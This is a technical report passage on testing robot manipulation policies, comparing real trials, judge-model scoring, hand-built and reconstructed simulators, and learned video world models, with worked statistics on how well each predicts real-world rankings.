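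The Toyota team used a more refined test with the same type of guarantee, comparing paired outcomes one at a time until they could decide or ran out of trials. When trials stop early, the measured gap tends to overstate the true difference, because a lucky streak makes stopping more likely. The makers can use such a test to choose between A and B, but they should measure the winner's success rate in separate trials or use an interval that accounts for the early stop.

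### People, sensors and judge models

All of these calculations assume that every verdict is correct. People usually provide the reference verdicts, but they make mistakes too. In the Toyota study, a separate group checked the score sheets for about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 real trials. The two groups disagreed on 2.31 per cent of the success verdicts and 6.25 per cent of the answers to individual questions. These figures don't include errors that both groups made. An error rate of about 2 per cent is tolerable when comparing success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, at least if the errors don't favour one policy.

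Sensors with fixed rules are more consistent. A switch under the rack could detect that something heavy is resting on it, at almost no cost per trial, but it couldn't distinguish an upright mug from one on its side, or detect a chip. Fixed rules also tend to produce the same mistakes repeatedly. Google's early grasp check, for example, kept missing thin objects.

Judge models can score tasks that have no suitable sensor. Zhou and colleagues use such a model in their system, AutoEval. To prepare a new task, a person collects about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which takes less than ten minutes, and the researchers fine-tune a vision-language model on them to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" A second network learns to reset the scene from about 100 demonstrations. Software keeps the arm within a safe area, restarts failed motors, and messages a person if several resets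 fail.

AutoEval automatically tested six policies on five tasks, such as folding a cloth and closing a drawer, with 50 attempts per policy and task. Its success rates had a correlation of 0.942 with those from trials that people ran and scored, and it rarely put two policies in the wrong order. In a separate 24-hour run, one station completed about 850 attempts and needed a person three times. The paper estimates that this took three minutes of human work instead of about 16 hours.

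A high correlation across policies of very different quality doesn't mean that the system can separate two similar ones, which depends more on the error rate of individual verdicts. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts at the aubergine task and found that the judge model had wrongly scored three as successes. These errors made up 6 per cent of the attempts, with an exact interval from about 1 to 17 per cent, and raised the measured success rate by six percentage points. But only a failed attempt can become a false success. The same policy had a high success rate on this task in the real trials, so failures were probably a minority of the 50. If so, the judge model wrongly scored considerably more than 6 per cent of the failures.

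Judge models seem to be even less accurate in unfamiliar scenes. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rank attempts recorded in six scenes that their own model had not seen in training. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, was 0.64 for their best model and between 0.01 and 0.50 for the rival models. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that the model put about 82 per cent of pairs in the right order. Because the test measured ranking rather than pass-or-fail verdicts, its results can't be converted into an error rate for counting racked mugs. They do suggest that a judge model needs checking in the kitchen where it will work, as do Jiang and colleagues' automatic progress scores, which disagreed with a person's in one attempt in ten.

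The effect of judge error on a success rate follows from a short formula:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge scores as successes, and f is the share of real failures that it also scores as successes. Suppose a judge has an s of 98 per cent and an f of 30 per cent. If policies A and B have true success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, the judge will report about 91 and 84 per cent. A's reported rate is close to its true rate because the two types of error nearly cancel out, but the difference between the policies has shrunk from 10 points to 6.8. Detecting this smaller difference with the same power would take about 360 trials per policy instead of 199. The judge inflates the scores of poor policies most, so a policy that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would score about 44 per cent.

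More trials make these wrong figures more precise without making them more correct. If the makers know s and f, they can solve the formula for p:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

However, f is hard to measure for a good policy because it rarely fails. A's 50 trials include only five failures. If the judge misreads one of them, the exact confidence interval for f runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent, which is too wide to use for a correction. The makers could add staged failures, such as a mug hanging off the rack or hidden behind the arm, but these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

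The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both policies. Suppose B tends to leave its misplaced mugs just behind the rack, where they look right to the camera, so that f is 70 per cent for B and 10 per cent for A. The measured rates are then about 89 per cent for A and 92 per cent for B, which wrongly ranks B above A. People therefore need to check a random sample of verdicts for each policy, including apparent successes.

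### Comparisons across many laboratories

Even a flawless test of policies A and B on one counter doesn't show how they would compare elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads a comparison over seven academic institutions that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene and writes any instruction, and a central server assigns two of seven policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs both from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and states which was better and why.

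Unlike the procedure for the mug arm, this one has no common success criterion, because evaluators decide for themselves what makes a policy better. They often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it had moved faster.

To turn these preferences into a ranking, a standard method gives each policy an ability score θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

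If A's ability is one unit higher, A should win about 73 per cent of the comparisons. The method assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. But you can't tell which policy is better from a task that neither can do, and some policies are good at only some kinds of task. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how difficult each task is and how that difficulty differs between policies.

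RoboArena's evaluators collected 612 pairwise comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task. The resulting 4,284 attempts provided a reference ranking. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched this reference more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. However, the reference came from the same evaluators, scenes and tasks as the pairwise comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage over the conventional test. The result supports testing on varied tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

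Several groups ran larger real-robot evaluations in 2026. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) covers 100 tasks on each of three robot platforms, and criticises earlier studies for comparing few methods on few tasks. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes the REAL-I competition, which had a simulation stage followed by a stage on physical robots. In the physical stage, teams' policies turned metal parts upright, moved bottles and scanned parcels.

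RoboColosseum is the largest of these by number of sites. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites in 41 days, with up to 30 full-time operators and four types of robot. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were competitive with the specialised policies. None of the eight succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category of task. Overall, 30.7 per cent of attempts succeeded on the tasks evaluators rated easiest, and 0.4 per cent on those they rated hardest. The evaluators rated difficulty when they recorded the results, so watching both policies in a comparison fail may have made some tasks seem harder.

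Their figures also suggest that a stable ranking takes more than the 100 comparisons in RoboArena. On average, random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons put 90 per cent of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data did, and 95 per cent agreement took about 4,750. Choosing the most uncertain pairs to compare next reduced the number needed for 90 per cent agreement to between 400 and 500. These numbers are optimistic because the researchers checked each subset against the full data, which includes that subset. When they instead split the sites into two halves, the rankings from the two halves agreed on about 85 per cent of pairs for two of the robots but only 59 per cent for a third, where chance would give 50 per cent.

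In a second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned the five VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each task and ran 25 trials per policy and task. On the Franka arm, π0.5 rose from last place without fine-tuning to first place with it, and put the mug on the coaster in all 25 trials. The tasks and scoring differed between the two parts, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a buyer who had picked a policy for that arm from the first ranking would have rejected the one that ranked first after fine-tuning.

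## Testing in a hand-built simulator and measuring the gap to reality

Telling policies A and B apart takes about 398 trials, or almost 19 hours on the mug arm. A simulator can run that many rollouts in under an hour. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot test set-ups. It runs about seven times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a 60-second attempt at the mug would take less than nine seconds, and resetting the scene would take almost no time.

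Those rollouts would show which policy does better in the simulator. That policy may not do better on the real counter, because the simulated arm differs from the real one in ways that may affect A and B unequally.

### Where a simulator departs from the real arm

In rigid-body simulation, most errors come from the values people enter and the effects they leave out, and rarely from the equations the physics engine solves at each step.

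How objects behave on contact depends on their shape, mass and friction, which simulators usually approximate. For SIMPLER, Li and colleagues used simplified convex shapes to detect collisions. They gave most objects a uniform density, looked up by material, and chose friction coefficients typical of the material. A real mug is heavier on the handle side and harder to grip when wet.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation, but a dishcloth can bend anywhere. A physics engine has to represent the cloth as many connected points, and nobody can look up how stiff the connections should be. SIMPLER therefore uses mostly rigid objects.

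The simulator also has to produce the camera images that the policy sees. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the movements of a real arm with simulated images and found evidence that the images caused most of the difference between simulated and real results. They suspect the cause is details that people barely notice, such as slightly different lighting or a missing shadow between two objects.

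Finally, the arm may not move as commanded. A policy often outputs a target position, and a controller turns it into motor force using a rule such as

τ = p·(q* − q) − d·v

where q* is the target position of a joint, q its present position and v its speed. The stiffness p determines how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and the damping d how strongly it resists fast movement. Real motors also respond with a delay. If the real gripper moves at 300 millimetres a second and responds 50 milliseconds later than the simulated one, it is 15 millimetres behind, which is enough to miss a mug's handle.

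### Fitting, randomising and rebuilding

One remedy is to fit the simulator's parameters to measured movements. Li and colleagues took recordings of real demonstrations, replayed the same commands in the simulator and compared the gripper's path with the recorded one. They then searched for the stiffness and damping that minimised

L(p, d) = average distance between the two paths + average difference in rotation

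in three rounds, each with a narrower range of values. Before this, they had copied the settings of the real controller, and the simulated gripper missed a drink can that the real one had picked up. With the fitted values, it picked up the can.

The fit also made the simulator better at ranking policies. When the researchers deliberately used worse stiffness and damping values, the error L rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and then 0.432. Their measure of ranking mistakes, defined in the next part, rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and then 0.100.

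Replaying an arm's movements doesn't reveal the friction of the objects it handles. Li and colleagues therefore varied the can's mass and the friction of the fingers and cabinet joints within plausible ranges. Success rates changed by up to 15 per cent, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. So a wrong friction coefficient may make a predicted success rate much less accurate while having little effect on which of two policies looks better.

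A second remedy is to randomise the simulator settings that nobody has measured, such as friction. Engineers originally did this in training so that a policy couldn't rely on any one value. In a test, they can average the results over many values instead of trusting a single guess.

However, the average depends on the range someone chose. In the earlier example, the arm needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.37 to lift the mug. If the simulator draws the coefficient uniformly from 0.30 to 0.50, the mug slips in about 34 per cent of rollouts. With a range from 0.35 to 0.55, it slips in about 9 per cent. Neither figure is a prediction of how often real mugs slip unless their friction varies in the same way.

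SIMPLER also found that averaging results over simulated scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting and table textures predicted real results less well than using one scene that looked like the real one. This is probably because the varied scenes looked less like the real camera images.

Random variation is more useful for finding what a policy is sensitive to. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) moved the cameras in two simple simulated tasks. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 85 per cent of rollouts when they moved the external camera, but in only 60 per cent when they moved the one on the robot's wrist. An engineer who sees this result has reason to check how firmly the wrist camera is mounted.

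The third remedy is to rebuild a particular real scene from images. Li and colleagues pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and transferred real colours and textures to the objects and the arm. In a test with three policies on opening and closing drawers, matching the background and the drawer but not the arm produced worse ranking mistakes than matching nothing. Matching the arm as well gave the best result.

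A pasted photograph works only for a fixed camera, and many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. Jain and colleagues' system, PolaRiS, therefore reconstructs the whole scene in three dimensions. A person films the scene for two to five minutes, and software represents it as many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The discs provide the images, and a surface extracted from them provides the shapes for the physics engine. Building a new environment takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

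The video doesn't show how heavy or slippery anything is. PolaRiS uses the physics engine's default contact settings, and users can estimate the masses. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) derives models of soft objects from videos of somebody handling them.

PolaRiS needed more than a good reconstruction to rank policies accurately. Jain and colleagues first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations, mixed with its original data, to adapt it to the simulated images. The demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, so they didn't teach the test tasks. Too much of this training made the predictions worse again. Even with brief training, the evaluator is testing a slightly altered copy of each policy and has to assume that the changes don't favour one policy over another.

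### Two measures of agreement

Suppose the makers of the mug arm have two more policies, C and D, and test all four both ways. The figures are again invented.

| Policy | Success in real trials | Success in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 65% |
| D | 30% | 25% |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line:

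r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Rᵢ is a policy's real score, Sᵢ is its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, here 65 and 55. The real scores differ from their average by 25, 15, −5 and −35, and the simulated scores by 15, 5, 10 and −30. Multiplying each policy's two differences and adding the products gives 375 + 75 − 50 + 1,050 = 1,450. The denominator is √(2,100 × 1,250), or about 1,620, so r is 0.89. If the points lay exactly on a rising straight line, r would be 1, and if there were no linear relationship, it would be 0.

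Most of that 0.89 comes from policy D, which does badly in both tests. Without D, r falls to 0.33, although the simulator has not changed. A team can therefore get a high correlation by including one or two very poor policies.

Li and colleagues proposed a second measure, mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, partly to deal with this. For each policy, it takes the pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order and finds the largest real difference among them. It then averages these differences over all N policies:

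MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Here V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders policies i and j wrongly and 0 if it orders them correctly. The simulator's only mistake in the table is ranking C above B, when B's real score is 0.20 higher. The largest violations for A, B, C and D are 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0, and their mean, the MMRV, is 0.10. Lower is better. If the real scores of B and C had differed by only 0.02, the same mistake would have given an MMRV of 0.01, which is sensible because such a small difference could easily be luck.

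MMRV ignores the size of the simulated differences. If the simulator gave the four policies 95, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the order would be right and MMRV would be 0, even though B would look nearly useless. Pearson's r would drop to 0.73.

Neither measure shows whether the simulator's success rates are right. A simulator that gave the policies 9, 8, 6 and 3 per cent would have a perfect r of 1 and MMRV of 0. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports three policies that succeeded in 48, 60 and 32 per cent of real trials on a task that involved storing a marker pen, but in only 4, 20 and 0 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation was still 0.915, and MMRV was 0.

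These results are less impressive than they look because they come from so few policies. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a test of three policies would still produce an r of 0.9 or more about one time in seven. With four policies, the chance of reaching 0.89 is about one in twenty. A random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six.

Pooling several tasks adds points to the graph but can hide errors in how the simulator ranks policies. Suppose policies A and B succeed in 90 and 80 per cent of real trials on an easy task, and in 20 and 10 per cent on a hard one. In the simulator, they succeed in 80 and 90 per cent of trials on the easy task, and in 10 and 20 per cent on the hard one. The simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet r across the four points is 0.96, because both policies do much better on the easy task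 in simulation, as they do in reality. To choose a policy, an evaluator needs the agreement within each task.

A policy can also succeed equally often in the simulator and on the real robot but fail at different stages of the task. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the stages at which real and simulated attempts stop. If a policy fails 20 per cent of the time in both, but always while grasping in the simulator and always while placing on the real robot, the success rates match, yet the study's measure shows a disagreement of 20 points. An engineer who relied on the simulator would try to fix the grasping when the real robot's problem is placing.

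Researchers testing vehicles also often compare individual parts of the system. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), their measures include how well the vehicle recognises its surroundings, the path it follows and how closely simulated sensor data resemble real data.

### How well simulators have predicted real trials

Researchers had already used Pearson's r to compare simulated and real tests of robots that navigate through rooms. Li and colleagues applied this method to robots that handle objects, added MMRV and released the simulated environments. Many later projects follow their method. Their study covers about 1,500 attempts. In the main comparison, they tested six policies on one type of robot, which had to pick up a drink can, move objects next to each other, and open or close drawers. Averaged over these three groups of tasks, r was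 0.924 and MMRV was 0.056. With the randomised scenes, the figures were 0.778 and 0.143.

Three of the six policies were the same network at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning. The resulting wide range of ability makes a high r easier to achieve, so the low MMRV is more reassuring.

The study also used the simulator to predict an effect that had not yet been tested on the real robot. In the simulator, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colours of the robot's arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less so. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in different gift papers, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more. Such a prediction is useful even if the simulator's success rates are wrong.

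A simulator that matches reality for one set of policies may not match it for another. Zhou and colleagues used SIMPLER alongside their automated real-robot tests, and found that one policy did very poorly at putting the aubergine in the sink in simulation but often succeeded in reality. They concluded that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is a broader comparison of three simulators, using five newer VLAs, nine tasks, 1,115 real trials and 11,800 rollouts. SIMPLER's average r was only 0.40 and its MMRV 0.128. *REALM* (2025), a simulated benchmark whose developers worked on matching the real arm's control, scored best, with an r of 0.79 and an MMRV of 0.030. A little extra training in that simulator improved these figures to 0.88 and 0.015.

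The averages hide large differences between types of change. The third simulator, VLA-Arena, had an r of 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. A team that trusted it because of the wording result could be badly misled about lighting. The real rankings are uncertain too, since each policy had only five real trials per task for each type of change, or 45 over the nine tasks. With that many trials, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

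Some of the strongest results come from reconstructed scenes. Jain and colleagues tested four VLAs in six real environments and simulated copies of them, running each policy 20 times in each real environment and 50 times in its copy. The correlation (r) between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any environment was 0.81. The team also trained the policies on demonstrations from LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and tested them on it. Nearly all scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although some did well and others poorly on the real robot. NVIDIA warns that when training and testing use the same simulated environment, a high score may show only that the policy has memorised it.

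The quality of the reconstruction matters a great deal. In *ReVeal* (2026), r was 0.773, 0.850 or 0.960, depending on which of three methods the researchers used to rebuild the same workspaces. The study of reconstruction effects compared a default reconstruction with a carefully made one, using ten combinations of task and policy with 20 real trials of each. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots, reports that the careful version cut the average error from 17.5 to 7 points and raised r from 0.51 to 0.90. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. Because these three studies pool results across tasks, part of the correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty.

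Companies now sell this idea too. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims that its simulations predict which policies will do better on hardware and where they will fail. This is the right claim to make, but a buyer should ask how many policies and real trials support it.

Rebuilding real scenes one by one is slow, so Yang and colleagues instead assembled RoboLab's 120 tasks from a library of about 300 objects. They ran five policies, trained on real data, ten times on each task. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28 per cent of rollouts and the worst in 3.4 per cent, so the benchmark is far from saturated. They compared their ranking with the one from RoboArena's real trials. The four policies that appeared in both were in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24, and the Pearson correlation was 0.68.

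RoboArena's evaluators used other scenes and tasks, so this comparison supports RoboLab's overall ranking but not its results on any particular task. With ten rollouts per task, a success rate near 50 per cent is also uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues also say RoboLab doesn't properly cover cloth, cables and bags, or skills that need precise control of force.

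For the mug arm, these results suggest using a simulator to discard clearly bad policies and find what the policies are sensitive to. If A and B score within a few points of each other in the simulator, the makers still need real trials to choose between them. They also need some real trials to know which of the published correlations resembles their case.

### Racing drones and what they prove

Racing drones are a demanding test of simulation because they have no time to recover from a wrong prediction. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone trained in simulation. The first simulator was not accurate enough. At high speed, Swift's camera-based position estimate drifted, and the air pushed on the drone in ways that the hand-written equations did not capture.

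The team corrected the simulator using about 50 seconds of real flight on the racetrack. A motion-capture system, which tracks a drone with external cameras, recorded the drone's actual position. The team subtracted this from the drone's own estimate to get the perception error, and subtracted the simulator's predicted acceleration from the measured one to get the dynamics error. They fitted a statistical model to each error, then continued training in the simulator with both models added. Unlike fitting stiffness and damping, which adjusts numbers in existing equations, this method also corrects for effects that the equations leave out.

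Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human. Swift won 15 of the 25 races overall, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 79 per cent for its win rate. These results show that Swift could compete with champions, but not that it would beat them more than half the time.

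Swift flew on a track that its developers had prepared. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international competition in Abu Dhabi, where it beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest. This win is stronger evidence than Swift's flights that such methods work outside the laboratory that developed them. According to the university, the drone reached 95.8 kilometres an hour using a single forward-facing camera, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors.

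These races are real trials, and they show that a policy can learn very fast and precise flight largely in simulation. They are much weaker evidence of safety. Swift lost ten races, four because it collided with its opponent and four because it hit a gate. A collision in eight of 25 flights would be disastrous for a delivery drone, but it can be an acceptable risk in a race, where the goal is speed. Each race lasted well under half a minute, so all 25 total less than 15 minutes of flying.

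The conditions were also narrow, with gates in known places and no pedestrians, power lines or birds in the way. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift's perception depends on the surroundings looking much as they did during data collection, and that they had not trained it to recover after a crash. The makers of a delivery drone could correct a simulator with real flights in the same way, but they would have to collect those flights in the wind, light and places where their drone will work, and then test the drone for slow, cautious flight and safe landings.

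### Simulators that language models write

Writing a simulator by hand takes time, and language models can now do some of the work. To make a code world model, a language model reads a description of the rules and writes a program that calculates the next state from the current state and an action. The state is a list of named values, such as how many mugs are on the counter and which rack slots are full. Despite the name, this report counts a code world model as a simulator, because its rules are explicit and a person can read them.

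One way to check the program is to give it each recorded state and action and compare its prediction with the state that followed. If the log shows that putting a mug in slot three filled slot three, but the program fills slot four, the engineer or the language model can find the faulty line and correct it. A program that passes every comparison may still be wrong about situations missing from the log, such as the arm bringing a seventh mug to a rack with six slots.

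Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, use a check that needs no recordings. They accept a program if it runs without errors and meets certain conditions on a set of test cases. For the rack, one condition might be that mugs never appear from nowhere. In three small artificial worlds (a software project, an orchard and a queue of patients), the accepted programs exactly reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly got none of the 24 completely right.

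The difference comes partly from how errors accumulate. If a predictor gets each step wrong with probability ε, the chance that it gets all t steps right is about (1 − ε)ᵗ. With an error rate of 2 per cent, about 67 per cent of 20-step sequences would be entirely correct. A program with the right rules makes no such errors, no matter how long it runs.

But the reference in these tests was another program, so an exact match was possible in principle. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the rules are right. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a small, weak language model to write the programs, their check accepted all of them, although none handled every case correctly. Comparing the programs with recorded transitions could catch some of these mistakes if the recordings include the cases where they occur.

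For the mug arm, a code world model could check whether a plan puts two mugs in one slot or tries to close the dishwasher while its rack is out. It could not predict whether the fingers would slip on a wet mug unless somebody supplied the physics and the friction. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their method to worlds whose state and rules people can write down, and leave camera images to learned models. No one can write an exact rule that predicts the next camera image from the current image of a crumpled dishcloth and the gripper's movement.

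## Testing a policy inside a learned world model

A neural network trained on enough video can generate a plausible next image of a scene, even one with a crumpled dishcloth. An evaluator can use the network in place of the real kitchen. The policy needs no changes, because it still receives camera images and returns actions.

### The loop, step by step

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, describe a fully automatic version of this test. Applied to the mug arm, it would work like this:

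1. The evaluator takes one real image from each of three cameras and notes the arm's joint angles. Everything after this is a prediction.
2. The policy receives the images, the angles and the instruction, and outputs a chunk of actions, here joint speeds and a command to the gripper.
3. A short program uses the joint speeds to update the joint angles, and calculates from them where the gripper should be.
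4. The world model takes the recent images and the gripper's new positions, and generates the next four frames for all three cameras.
5. The policy receives the newest frame and the updated angles, and chooses its next actions.
6. After 30 seconds of video, a judge model scores the attempt.

The evaluator repeats this from many starting images and averages the scores. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, write the estimate in roughly this form:

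p̂ = average of R̂(o₀, ô₁, …, ô_H, g)

with aₜ ~ π(ôₜ, g) and ôₜ₊₁ ~ T̂( · | ôₜ, aₜ)

g is the goal, π the policy, T̂ the world model, H the horizon and R̂ the judge's verdict, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Running more rollouts reduces the random variation in the average but not the errors in T̂ or R̂.

The program in the third step assumes that the arm goes where the policy sends it. If a real robot's finger hits the rack, the finger stops and the joint sensors register this. In Jeon and colleagues' loop, the joint angles keep following the commands, so the policy may receive an image of a blocked arm with joint angles for an arm that kept moving.

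Only the policy receives the instruction in this system. This is a sensible precaution, because a video model given "put the mug on the rack" may generate video of the mug ending up on the rack whatever the arm does.

In a closed loop, the policy responds to the generated frames. A simpler test is to replay recorded actions. The evaluator gives the world model the first image of a real attempt and the actions the robot took, then compares the generated video with the real one. A closed loop has no such exact reference, because the policy soon acts a little differently from how it did in reality.

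But replay tests the world model, not a new policy. If the predicted mug slides three centimetres to the left, a closed-loop policy can see this and reach further left, while replayed actions still close the gripper where the mug used to be. *1X World Model* (2025), a report by the humanoid robot maker 1X, shows a similar case. A real robot had grasped a mug, but the world model had no information about the mug, so the generated robot made the same movement and closed its hand on nothing.

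### How the actions get in

Most video generators take a text prompt and sometimes an image. They have no input for joint speeds, so developers have to add one and train the network to generate video that matches those speeds.

The simplest method is to feed the raw numbers into the model. Quevedo and colleagues used a toy world of sliding blocks to compare this with turning the numbers into text and encoding the text with a language model. Both methods worked with one block. With three blocks, the text method lost precision as the rollout went on, while the raw-number method still produced the right movements.

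Another method is to turn the actions into a picture. Ma and colleagues draw the gripper's planned position and orientation as they would appear to the head camera, and stack this drawing with the frame the network is generating. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so for that view they supply a map of each pixel's line of sight, which helps the network tell camera motion from object motion.

They tested several methods on one small video model and measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. The score was 0.158 with no action input and only 0.162 with cross-attention, in which the network looks up the actions as a separate list. It was 0.353 with the stacked drawings.

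This doesn't rule out cross-attention in general. Jeon and colleagues use it in a model of the same family and size, and can still tell good policies from bad ones by its rollouts. The rest of the training also seems to matter a great deal.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the company's video generator, Veo 2, to take the current image and a series of future robot poses as input. The model generates the views from four cameras as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.

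*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) feeds the world model the signals inside the policy's network just before the policy outputs an action. In its tests, success rates predicted from these signals had a correlation of 0.94 with real ones, while two other encodings gave negative correlations. However, the signals may reveal which policy produced them as well as what the arm is about to do. A world model could then learn that certain signals tend to accompany successful videos, and predict success from that association without working out the effect of the policy's movements. The world model in *WorldEval* also receives the instruction, which adds to this concern.

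### Why the recordings must include failures

People who demonstrate a task for a robot usually succeed. If the mug rises in every recording after the fingers close, the network has no example of the fingers closing too high and tipping the mug over, so it will probably generate a rising mug in that case too.

1X saw this problem in its own model. Without failures in the training data, objects moved into more convenient positions, the hand could grasp things out of its reach, and obstacles didn't obstruct enough. The most useful data came from policies acting on their own, especially when they failed. Failures that people staged by remote control were peculiar in obvious ways and did not help the model recognise the subtler failures of real policies.

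The model also needs recordings of the objects the robot handles. With little data on an air fryer, 1X's model treated the tray and the body as one piece, and the robot in the generated video pulled the whole appliance off the counter. With more data, the tray slid out as it should.

Ma and colleagues built their test data from roughly equal parts of human demonstrations and attempts by policies, with both successes and failures. They also recommend adding general videos of physical events to the robot recordings, because this raised the average of seven video measures from 0.565 to 0.614, but their figures only weakly support this recommendation. The gain came from one measure, which rewards stable textures, and they found that this measure goes down as a world model gets better at predicting outcomes. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

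A shortage of failures affects some policies more than others. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar policy may therefore score too high relative to a familiar one. Their model still ranked the policies correctly, but an evaluator can't count on that when two policies perform similarly.

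### What a rollout costs

Jeon and colleagues used about 100 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end graphics processors, to generate 4,186 rollouts. That is about 86 seconds of computing for each 30-second rollout, not including judging. If computing time grows in proportion to rollout length, a 60-second attempt at the mug would take about 172 seconds, almost the same as the 170 seconds for a trial.

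The saving comes from running rollouts in parallel and without supervision. An evaluator can rent a hundred processors for an hour much more easily than a hundred robot arms. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per processor-hour, the mug rollout would cost about 14 cents. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 2,500 real attempts took 100 hours of human work, or 144 seconds per attempt.

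The world model has to be built first, though, and the computing and data this takes vary widely. Quevedo and colleagues trained theirs on two processors in five days. Ma and colleagues used 32 processors and nearly 13,000 hours of video, including about 3,900 hours of their own robot recordings. The mug arm could complete about 82,000 trials in those 3,900 hours.

Checking the predictions also takes real trials, over 1,000 for WorldEval and over 1,600 for the Veo simulator. The makers of the mug arm need only 398 trials to compare policies A and B, so a world model wouldn't be worth building for that one decision. It would be more useful to 1X, because one round of training can produce dozens of versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and each would need hundreds or thousands of real attempts to test.

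### What the studies tested

The main studies sound alike but differ in what they compared.

| Study | Did the policy respond to generated frames? | What the comparison rests on | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues, WorldGym | Yes | Policy rankings in a hand-built simulator | GPT-4o |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues, WorldEval | Apparently not | Four policies on a real robot | Gemini 2.0 |
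| 1X | Unclear | Checkpoints and variants of the company's own policies | The world model's own success score |
| Gemini Robotics Team, Veo simulator | Yes | Eight versions of one policy, five of them in altered scenes | People |
| Jeon and colleagues, RoboWorld | Yes | Eight policies on real robots | GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a check |
| Ma and colleagues, GigaWorld-1 | Yes, in the closed-loop tests | Success rates on four tasks, not a ranking of policies | People and a fine-tuned judge model |

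Quevedo and colleagues' method, now better known as WorldGym, was an early attempt to test policies inside a learned world model. They ran policies in both their model and LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and the policies ranked in the same order in both. This shows that a learned model can imitate a simulator. For real robots, they replayed real runs in the model. The generated arms moved much as the real ones had, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

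WorldEval directly compares results from a learned world model with real trials. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested four quite different policies on a two-armed robot, with 40 attempts per task. On three tasks, the correlations between the two sets of results were 0.96, 0.89 and 0.98, averaging 0.94. A hand-built simulation of the same tasks averaged only 0.41. With just four policies, any one of the high correlations could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for all three, although the same four policies were used each time.

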